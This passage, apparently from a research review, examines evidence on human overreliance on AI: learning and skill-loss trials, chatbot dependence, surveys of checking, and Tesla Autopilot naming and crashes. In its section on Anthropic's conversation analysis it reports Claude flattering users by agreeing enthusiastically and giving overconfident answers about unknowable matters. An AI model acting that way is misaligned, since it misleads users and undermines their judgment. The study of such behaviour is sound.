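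Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem reported slightly lower well-being than the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice on hobbies. People who are ready to change something may be more likely both to act on advice and to feel better later.

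Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether using one is better or worse for well-being than not using one. It had a baseline and a follow-up but covered only a single conversation, so it provides little evidence about dependence.

### Learning less with help

Researchers can measure skill more directly by testing people without the AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, did this with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised individually and then took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to practise with books and notes only, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a tutor based on the same model.

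Unlike the plain chatbot, the tutor was instructed to give hints without revealing the whole answer, and its instructions contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

| Students practised with | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor | 65% | 32% |

(The scores for the two AI groups are the control group's averages plus the estimated effects.) The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127%. Its estimated effect on the exam was a loss of 0.4 points out of 100, and the margin of error includes losses of up to about 3 points. The redesign therefore removed most or all of the harm, but it didn't help students learn more than they would have from their books.

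The plain chatbot could have harmed learning by giving students wrong answers or by sparing them the work. The students' most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and it answered correctly only 51% of the time when the researchers tested it with this question. Its errors lowered practice scores sharply. But students did not do significantly worse on exam problems that matched the practice problems it often got wrong. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch".

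This is plausible, but the data are inconclusive. For problems the chatbot always solved correctly, the estimated exam loss was 3.5 points, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The tutor also fixed both possible causes at once, so the trial can't show whether hints alone would have been enough. A more accurate chatbot would mislead students less but would also make copying more rewarding.

Students with the plain chatbot did worse on the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but they hadn't. Both groups would therefore have been poor judges of their own reliance.

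The tutor had the solutions but withheld them to protect practice, so its refusals were not abstentions in the usual sense. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* also favours such limits. It concludes that an AI mentor can help students control their own learning if it is not allowed to give answers and focuses on strategy and reflection, but the paper calls for longer follow-up.

Adults who already have related skills can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, about 15% of the available marks, though the paper reports the difference as 17%. Using AI did not save significant time on average,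 partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it.

The largest gap was in questions about finding faults in code, the skill people need to supervise an AI programmer. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the AI group, so they had more practice at fixing them.

From screen recordings, Shen and Tamkin identified six ways of using the assistant:

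| What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
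| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked it to explain concepts may have scored well because they were more curious or more skilled to begin with. The highest score also comes from only two people. To show that these habits protect learning, a trial would have to assign people to them or build them into the product. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as people who pasted it, so an interface that merely slows people down may not teach them anything.

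The study was randomised but short. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, notes in its summary that the quiz covered concepts people had used only minutes earlier. It therefore measured what they learned during the session, not what they remembered later. Newer work is consistent with the study's findings. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) reports that coding agents, which do more of the work themselves, improve productivity but harm understanding. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novices built an application with unrestricted AI help, and the researchers then removed code that made it robust. The novices looked for the fault mainly in the buttons and other visible parts instead of the code that fetched the data.

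Keeping the control group from using AI will be difficult in longer trials, as it was in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. In the first pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter instructions, about 25% still did. The researchers solved this by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens, which was possible for an hour-long session but would not be for a year-long trial.

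### Losing a skill already learned

Failing to learn something new, as students and programmers can, is different from losing an existing skill. Evidence on skill loss comes mainly from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the doctor's screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage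 points.

This was an observational study, so something else that changed during those months may explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would make adenomas rarer, but more of them were men, which would make them more common. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation and general trends as other possible explanations. Doctors may also have missed more adenomas because they were busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, noted in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382.

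It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered, because doctors found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after the introduction of AI as before. The doctors also kept switching between days with AI and days without it, so they may have kept their skill but paid less attention on the days without it. That would still be bad for patients, but retraining might not fix it.

A Norwegian trial followed doctors for longer and found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors, first without AI, then with it and then after its removal. The trial counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

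| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors find polyps while they used it. After it was removed, neither group found significantly more or fewer polyps than at the start, once the researchers had accounted for differences between patients and doctors. The trial therefore found no evidence that using the AI had changed the doctors' own skill.

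This result makes the Polish finding less alarming but doesn't refute it. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a possible fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced doctors were also gaining practice throughout the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill, although Pedersen and colleagues found no sign that detection changed over time. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and no group worked without AI throughout.

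Neither study tested a different AI design. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that explanations or cognitive forcing might protect doctors' skills, but so far this is only a proposal.

### Emotional dependence and time spent

People can also come to depend on a chatbot for company or comfort. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied this dependence. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic.

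The trial measured dependence with two questionnaires, each scored from 1 to 5. One measures emotional dependence, which covers distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. The other measures problematic use, which covers excessive, compulsive use that damages other parts of life. The trial also measured loneliness and contact with other people.

The randomly assigned mode clearly affected how long people talked, with daily averages of 4.4 minutes for text, 5.6 for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the engaging voice. Among people who talked for the same amount of time, emotional dependence was slightly lower in the voice groups than in the text group, by 0.07 points with the neutral voice and 0.11 with the engaging one. People who discussed personal topics scored 0.06 points lower than those with a free choice of topic.

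But comparing people who spent the same amount of time talking removes part of the benefit of randomisation. If the engaging voice makes people talk for longer, and longer use makes them more dependent, this comparison leaves out that part of the voice's effect, so it can't show which version leaves people more dependent overall.

Heavier users ended the trial with more emotional dependence, more problematic use, more loneliness and less contact with others. This is a correlation, because people chose how long to talk beyond the required minimum. Heavy use may increase dependence, or people who are becoming attached may use the chatbot more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's earlier scores, but that can't account for events during the trial, such as a breakup in the second week that made someone both lonelier and more talkative.

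The same caution applies to the finding that people who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. The researchers measured trust only at the end, so people may have come to trust the chatbot because they had grown attached to it. If trust does cause dependence, a chatbot that corrected excessive trust by stating its limits might also reduce dependence.

The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks of use raised or lowered loneliness. It also first measured dependence after a week of use, so it would have missed any change in the first few days. At that point, the average emotional dependence score was only 1.45 out of 5, and most participants were far from the kind of dependence that worries clinicians.

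Neither scale measures whether a person can still make decisions alone. The woman on warfarin could stop reading leaflets and still score 1 on both, because she feels no distress when the chatbot is unavailable. Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults found a similar mismatch. Fang and colleagues suggest that heavy practical use may reflect a "cognitive dependence" in which people lose confidence in their own decisions, but they did not test this. A test would require a task done without the chatbot as well as a questionnaire.

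They also suggest that a chatbot could become more distant as a person uses it more, but their own results give some reason to doubt this idea. Among heavy users, the neutral voice, which was the least supportive version, was associated with more problematic use and less contact with other people than text was.

### Honest claims over months

The studies differ in which parts of a good long-term design they include:

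| Study | Random assignment | Use of AI | Test without AI | Group without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Yes | One conversation | No | No |
| Bastani and colleagues | Yes, by classroom | Four sessions in a term | Straight after practice | Yes |
| Shen and Tamkin | Yes | One session | Minutes later | Yes |
| Budzyń and colleagues | No | About three months | On days without AI | No |
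| Pedersen and colleagues | No | Usually about 100 procedures or more | After removal | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes, between versions | Daily for four weeks | No | No |

None of these trials varied how honestly the system described its abilities or uncertainty. The evidence that honest claims improve reliance comes from single-session experiments, so it may not apply to months of use. People might learn what a chatbot's hedges mean and judge its answers better, or they might stop noticing the hedges.

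The mathematics trial suggests that honesty alone would only partly protect skill. If the plain chatbot had accurately marked its answers as uncertain for the half of the problems it got wrong, students might have worked on those problems themselves and learned from them. But they would have had even more reason to copy the other answers, and copying correct answers would have taught them no more than before. Hints address this problem because they leave the student some work to do even when the system has the correct answer.

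A trial could test this by giving people the same chatbot in two versions, one that states its doubts accurately and one that sounds confident throughout, along with a third group that has no chatbot. It would test everyone without AI at the start, after several months and again some weeks later. To detect a difference *d* between two groups with 80% probability, at the usual 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

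*n* = 15.7 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. In the mathematics trial, *s* was 27.7 points and the plain chatbot's harm was 5.4 points, which gives about 410 people per group. If honest claims prevented only half of that harm, *d* would be 2.7 and each group would need about 1,650 people. Luettgau and colleagues recruited more than 2,300 people and kept about 95% of them for two to three weeks, so a trial of this size is realistic, although keeping people for months would be harder. AI companies could run one more easily than anyone else, because they already have the users and can change what the chatbot says.

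## Records of real use and surveys of users

Companies that run chatbots hold records of millions of conversations that people started for their own reasons. These records cover far more people than any trial could, but they seldom show what someone did after closing the chat. Researchers can ask about that in surveys, but people may misremember what they did or prefer not to admit it.

### Conversations that could mislead people

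In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time. The researchers rated each conversation for three kinds of "disempowerment potential" to find out how often a conversation might leave someone "situationally disempowered", meaning that the person holds inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not truly their own, or acts against their values.

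| What the conversation could distort | How the potential arises | A severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The chatbot could give the user a false picture of reality | It confirms a delusion or presents invented information |
| Value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to the chatbot | She says she trusts only its ethical guidance |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve her values | She hands over many decisions in several parts of her life |

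Disempowerment in this sense overlaps with overreliance and overdependence but is not the same as either. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately or live by her values, so someone who can't navigate by the stars because she has GPS is not disempowered. A single message that misrepresents what a person thinks counts as disempowerment even if she never uses a chatbot again.

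One Claude model removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger Claude model then rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". A tool called Clio grouped similar cases and summarised them, so the researchers could study patterns without reading users' chats.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000.

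The cases were most common in conversations about personal matters. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential of some kind in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on health and wellness or on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

Many of these cases involved overclaims. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by enthusiastically agreeing with the user, and next most often by giving precise answers to questions that nobody could answer precisely. It rarely made things up outright. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt. If a user asks whether her boyfriend still loves her and the chatbot puts the chance at 80%, it is claiming more than it can know, because it knows him only from her description.

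The rates are rough, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise estimates. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this test is lenient because a "severe" rating counts as a match where a person chose "moderate". Small errors also matter more when cases are rare. The severe rate for beliefs amounts to about 1,140 conversations. If the model had wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be false alarms. The first filter also missed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

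### What "potential" means

A conversation has disempowerment potential if it could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, whether or not it does. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls access to prescription drugs and shapes what patients understand about their health. That always carries a potential for harm, even when a good doctor causes none.

Suppose a woman on warfarin tells a chatbot that ibuprofen must be safe for her, and it agrees. The chat log records the false reassurance, but not whether she took the ibuprofen, read the leaflet or rang the pharmacist.

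Some users come back and report what happened. Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of regretted or inauthentic actions in 0.018%. For example, people sent messages that Claude had drafted to a partner or relative and then wrote that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no cases of distorted value judgments in this sample. They think these rates are probably a lower bound, because most people would not return to tell a chatbot that its advice had gone wrong. Most of those who had adopted a false belief still held it, so they had no regret to express. However, a model also did this rating, and its false positives could make the estimates too high.

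The study also can't follow a person from one conversation to the next, so it measures overdependence poorly. The researchers rated signs of dependence within each conversation, and in the severe cases people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first. But if a woman had stopped reading medicine leaflets and asked Claude one brief question about medicines every day for a year, she wouldn't appear dependent in any of the 365 conversations.

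### A rise over time, and high ratings

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal questions can't explain the whole increase.

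The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. As models improve, people may also have fewer basic failures to complain about, so troubling conversations would make up a larger share of those with ratings. The data can't separate these explanations.

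Users gave a thumbs up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential than to conversations in general. Ratings were above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had acted in a way they regretted. Users may therefore give lower ratings for a harm only once they have noticed it. In experiments, people also preferred confident advice, whether or not the confidence was justified. However, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer, and each rating covered a whole conversation.

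Training models on such ratings might make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude, generated up to 32 answers to each, and picked the one with the highest score. This barely changed how common disempowering answers were. Anthropic's standard training signal therefore did not seem to encourage the behaviour, but it did little to discourage it.

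### An assistant that declines to answer

AVA, a research assistant for development policy, answers only from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports, so the limits of its knowledge are clearer than Claude's. *Learning from AVA* describes how several models split a question into parts, search the reports and draft an answer with citations. Each citation opens the relevant page with the passage highlighted. Another model then checks each claim in the draft and measures coverage (the share of claims that the reports directly support) and agreement (how consistent independent sources are). If either is too low, AVA says it doesn't know, explains why and suggests other ways to ask.

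This boundary is much easier to draw than one between true and false claims. AVA can check whether a report supports a claim, but the report may be wrong or out of date. A similar assistant for the woman on warfarin might answer only from approved drug leaflets and decline to discuss her sister's herbal mixture.

The evaluation of AVA ran from May to August 2025 with more than 2,200 people in 116 countries. It used usage logs, surveys and 20 interviews to measure how people used AVA, whether they liked it and how much time they thought AI saved them. It did not measure how often people accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones, so it provides little direct evidence about calibrated reliance.

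When AVA declined to answer, some users rephrased the question. One treated the refusal as a sign of a gap in the research and called it "half of the answer". Others were annoyed, and one said they would go to Google if AVA kept refusing. These accounts come from 20 volunteers, so they can't show how common each response was. Someone who takes a declined question to a less careful system may get an invented answer anyway.

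Of the 20 people interviewed, 17 gave the citations the highest possible rating for usefulness. They said they checked selectively, mostly when a claim was surprising or contained a number. Selective checking saves effort but will miss errors that sound plausible. One user said that AVA "does not fabricate", and the paper warns that users of a highly trusted system may stop checking. The interviewees reported no mismatches between claims and sources, but they had checked only some of the claims.

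AVA's evaluation had a randomised comparison group, but it leaves the main question about the design unanswered. The researchers gave about four in five registrants immediate access and made the rest wait. In the final survey, the two groups did not differ significantly in how much time they said AI saved them, and the estimates were slightly higher for those still waiting. Only 11% of those with access completed that survey, compared with 22% of those without, so the groups may no longer have been comparable.

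The paper's abstract nevertheless associates sustained use with 2.4 to 3.9 hours saved a week, based on a comparison of people who returned to AVA with people who used it once. Reported savings from AI fell in both groups between the first and last surveys, by 2.8 to 4.8 hours among one-time users and by 0.9 to 1.5 hours among returning users. The difference between those falls is only 1.8 to 3.3 hours and isn't significant at the usual 5% level. The abstract's larger figures match this difference plus the gap of about 0.6 hours that existed between the groups before anyone used AVA. Even the smaller estimate may arise only because people who found AI useful were more likely to come back.

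Neither comparison shows whether abstention or citations improved reliance, because everyone with access to AVA had both. To test this, the researchers would have had to give some users a version that answered every question or left out the links, and check whether users spotted AVA's errors.

### Less time on word problems

Usage data can support a causal claim if researchers find a difference that is unlikely to have a cause other than AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, May 2026) takes this approach with ten years of data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require the student to read and move a plot on the screen. If students use AI to avoid work, their time on word problems should have fallen relative to their time on graph problems after ChatGPT's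 release in late 2022.

The analysis of 3.2 million study records used the model

average log(time) = topic effect + quarter effect + β × *W* × *q*.

*W* is 1 for a word problem and 0 for a graph problem, and *q* is the number of quarters since ChatGPT's release. The topic effect accounts for some topics always taking longer, and the quarter effect accounts for anything that changes the time spent on both types of problem. β is then the extra change per quarter for word problems. For college students it was −0.0284, so after 11 quarters the time they spent on word problems relative to graph problems had fallen by about 27% (e^(−0.0284 × 11) ≈ 0.73).

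The drop was 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. This pattern is consistent with older students working with less supervision and having easier access to AI. Before ChatGPT, older students' times on word problems had been rising slightly relative to graph problems, so an existing trend doesn't explain the drop. ALEKS also didn't add its own AI tutor during this period.

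A second comparison used 12.2 million answers from a college placement test that students take either under supervision or alone. Time spent on word problems fell by 12% relative to graph problems without supervision, but did not change with it. If students had become faster at word problems, they should have been faster in both settings.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at whether students had learned less. They used questions the software had assigned at random, rather than those it had chosen to suit each student, so that its choices would not affect the results. Under supervision, the odds of a right answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the 11 quarters. If students had previously got 70% right, that would mean a fall to about 64%. The estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the margin of error for the fall runs from 2% to 44%. Without supervision,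 the odds of a right answer rose by 85%.

The paper argues that only AI use can explain why scores rose without supervision but fell under it. The rise is good evidence that students use AI during unsupervised tests, but it doesn't show why supervised scores fell, and the two changes could have different causes. For example, if students' reading had worsened after the pandemic, they would do worse on supervised word problems but could still use AI to get them right when alone. The supervised times and scores also come from the placement test, while the fall in study time comes from other courses, so nobody tracked the same students across both.

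The evidence that study habits changed is therefore much stronger than the evidence that learning suffered. A loss of learning is still plausible, because the randomised mathematics trial in Turkey found that students who practised with a plain chatbot learned less. The data contain no direct record of AI use, and four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

### What users say about their own reliance

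de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors*, surveyed 119 software professionals in 17 countries. Most said they would not be comfortable putting AI-written code into a live product without human review. Yet about half said that they often or very often turned to AI before documentation or colleagues, and a clear majority said they frequently relied on it instead of dealing with coworkers or attending meetings.

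These answers are compatible, because someone can review every line of code and still depend on AI for information. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system how to repair a payment function and carefully tests its solution. Testing protects her from a faulty repair, but she may never learn that her team plans to replace the function next month, which a colleague would have told her.

The paper describes engineers' search for information as "increasingly centered" on AI, but the survey took place only once, so it can't measure a trend. The survey also asked whether people would feel comfortable skipping review, not whether they had ever done so. Engineers know their profession expects them to review code, so they have a reason to say they would be uncomfortable skipping it. Most participants came from a paid online panel, and the researchers did not try to recruit a representative sample.

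The framing of survey questions about dependence also affects the answers. On most of the ten questions about addiction-like behaviour, such as feeling restless without AI, more than half of the engineers chose "often" or "very often". But when they described a working day without AI, 45 mentioned slower or harder work, 35 expected little or no effect, and only a few mentioned emotions. de Souza Santos and colleagues conclude that signs of addiction were marginal. They may be right, but a question about a working day prompts people to talk about productivity rather than whether they can control their use.

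*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults from the general public. The table shows the percentage who trusted each source at least somewhat on three of the six topics.

| Source | Health | Legal matters | Personal relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 97% | 97% | 78% |
| Online search | 82% | 85% | 48% |
| Friends and family | 80% | 76% | 90% |
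| Language models | 67% | 69% | 38% |
| Newspapers and television | 42% | 42% | 30% |
| Social media | 19% | 18% | 18% |

People's trust in language models on health was mostly moderate, with only 18% trusting them "very much". The survey did not measure how accurate the answers are or what people do with them, so it cannot show whether trust at 67% is too high. AI summaries in search results also make search harder to distinguish from language models.

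Respondents trusted language models least on personal relationships, a topic where Sharma and colleagues found some of the most worrying conversations. General scepticism may offer little protection, because people who ask a chatbot about their marriage probably trust it more than most people do. Among people who used language models at least weekly, 31% used them at least occasionally for personal or emotional support.

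Weekly use predicted trust far better than age, gender, education or politics did. Weekly users' odds of trusting the models were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other people, depending on the topic. Good experiences may build trust, or people who already trust the models may use them more.

The Oxford survey probably overstates how familiar the public is with AI. Enock and Margetts matched their sample to the UK population by age, gender and region, but everyone in it had volunteered for an online panel. Nearly 93% had used a language model, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC. The British government's science and technology department, DSIT, found in its 2025–26 survey that 59% of adults had used generative AI in the past three months. It also found that 74% worried that information from generative AI might be inaccurate, so people commonly know that AI makes errors, even if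 they don't know which answers to doubt.

### Reported and observed checking

Most people say they check what AI tells them. Three surveys covered this: *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) and *Alignment Debt* (2025). *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) instead recorded how often people used the references in chatbots' answers. In their experiment on warm chatbots, Yazan and colleagues recorded which websites participants visited.

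| Study | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *When Should I Trust This?* | What people said | 94.7% checked some answers; 14 people checked all and 39 checked none |
| *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* | What people said | 38% always checked, 51% checked selectively and 11% never did |
| *Alignment Debt* | What people said | 84.6% checked answers against outside sources |
| *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* | Use of references | Below 25% on every platform; with ChatGPT, people hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% |
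| Yazan and colleagues | Visits to ordinary websites | 82 of 199 people checked all six questions and 63 checked none |

Much of the gap between what people say about checking AI answers and what they do may come from measuring different things. Surveys usually measure how many people ever check, while click records measure how often they check. If everyone had a 12% chance of checking each answer, about 92% of people would have checked at least once after 20 questions (1 − 0.88²⁰) and could truthfully say they check some of the time.

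This can't explain why 38% of people in one survey said they always check, when hardly anyone said so in another. The surveys covered different groups and worded their questions differently, and saying they check carefully makes people look good. Students have an even stronger reason to give a flattering answer if AI use might count as cheating. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose work showed clear signs of AI use denied it.

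Records of behaviour have the opposite weakness, because they miss checking done elsewhere. If the woman on warfarin reads the paper leaflet after asking a chatbot, the chatbot's log will show that she opened no sources. In *Alignment Debt*, people who checked answers mostly used Google, which a count of clicks within the chatbot would also miss. Yazan and colleagues used a browser extension that recorded visits to other websites, and they found much more checking. But their participants knew they were in a study and had only six hard questions to answer, so they may have checked more than they would at home.

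Whether people check the answers most likely to be wrong or harmful matters more than how often they check. In *When Should I Trust This?*, 39% of people said high stakes prompted them to check. In the study of references, people often agreed with an answer without looking at its references, even on platforms whose references were less accurate, and their satisfaction remained high. Researchers could learn more by asking users how they check and comparing the answers with the same users' logs. AVA's researchers had already linked survey responses to user accounts, so for this comparison they would only have needed to record which citations each person opened.

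## Exaggerated product claims: cases from courts and regulators

People often form beliefs about an AI product from its name or advertising before they use it. Regulators have examined such claims most closely in cars. Tesla began using the name "Autopilot" in 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in 2016, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Both names refer to "Level 2" systems, which steer the car and control its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. A driver who reads a book instead is overrelying on the system, even if nothing goes wrong.

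### What drivers think the names permit

*What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020) reports a telephone survey of 2,005 American drivers about what they would consider safe while a driver-assistance system was on. Each person was asked about two randomly chosen system names out of five. The name "Autopilot" made people most likely to consider each activity in the survey safe. With "Autopilot", 48% thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for the other names, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *IIHS Report*. Six percent thought they could take a nap, compared with 3% for the others.

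Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the views of its owners or of people who had used Autopilot. That is true, since few of the drivers surveyed had experience with any such system. But the researchers assigned the names at random, so the differences in the answers must come from the names or from what people had already heard about them. The survey is therefore good evidence about first impressions, though owners also see warnings and learn from driving the car.

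*Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, 2022) reports a survey of about 600 regular users of three partially automated driving systems. The institute, which is funded by insurers, found that 53% of Cadillac Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving, compared with 42% of Tesla Autopilot users and 12% of Nissan ProPILOT Assist users.

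The name "Autopilot" sounded the most permissive to the public, but Super Cruise owners were the most willing to treat their car as self-driving, so the name alone cannot explain this willingness. Super Cruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel for long periods, and its commercials showed drivers clapping along to a song. The owners also differed in age, with most Super Cruise owners over 50 and a quarter of Autopilot owners under 35.

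### Crashes that attentive drivers could have avoided

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) reviewed 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) excludes 377 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or the evidence was unclear. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 14 people died in those crashes.

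For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard before the impact.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 130 metres in five seconds, so most of these drivers had time to brake. NHTSA could establish how the driver responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

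These figures are strong evidence that inattention contributed to many of the crashes, but they can't show how common inattention is. Drivers who looked up in time did not crash, so they don't appear in the data. NHTSA also could not calculate a reliable crash rate, because Tesla receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve airbags.

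NHTSA mainly blamed Autopilot's design. The system could operate in many conditions but did little to keep drivers attentive, and drivers crashed even though they had passed its attention checks. It also resisted manual steering and turned its own steering off when a driver made a correction, which could discourage drivers from staying involved. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed steering.

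NHTSA also criticised the name, which it said "may lead drivers to believe that the automation has greater capabilities than it does". This is plausible given Teoh's survey, but crash data do not show what a driver believed or why. A driver might look at her phone because the name misled her or because the car had handled the same road safely many times, or she might have done so in any car.

The investigation led to a recall in December 2023. In its filing, Tesla accepted that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse", as NHTSA noted when it later opened an inquiry into the recall. The remedy aimed to improve those controls and make it clearer to drivers which functions were on, and it did not require deciding whether the name had misled anyone.

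### The name or the technology?

The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) separated the effect of a description from the effect of the technology by describing the same system in two ways to 90 drivers who had never used a Level 2 system. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from training that emphasised its abilities and convenience. The other half learned about "DriveAssist" from training that emphasised its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both groups then drove a car with Super Cruise for about 31 miles on a highway.

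Participants in the AutonoDrive group more often believed, wrongly, that the system would respond to hazards such as a construction worker standing in the road. They kept their hands off the wheel for longer and were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system switched off unexpectedly. The slow responses are more worrying than the time with hands off the wheel, because Super Cruise is designed for hands-free driving.

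Neither group received false information, and both sets of materials included the important safety warnings. Emphasis alone can therefore create an overclaim. Driving the car did not fully correct the mistaken beliefs, and most of the differences in expectations persisted afterward (Singer, Tefft and colleagues, 2024, *Driver Expectations of a Partial Driving Automation System*). But the name and the training changed together, so the experiment can't show how much effect the name "AutonoDrive" would have had on its own.

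Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, varied the technology as well as its description. They modified a car so that its steering system could be more or less capable, and gave 96 drivers training that described it as one or the other. Some drivers therefore heard an accurate description, while others were told the system was better or worse than it was.

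On public roads, drivers with high expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whichever version of the system they had. This is the best evidence that a claim can change behaviour independently of the technology. However, in a staged emergency on a test track, neither the training nor the system's capability affected how quickly drivers responded. The emergency led drivers in all groups to keep their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more often afterwards.

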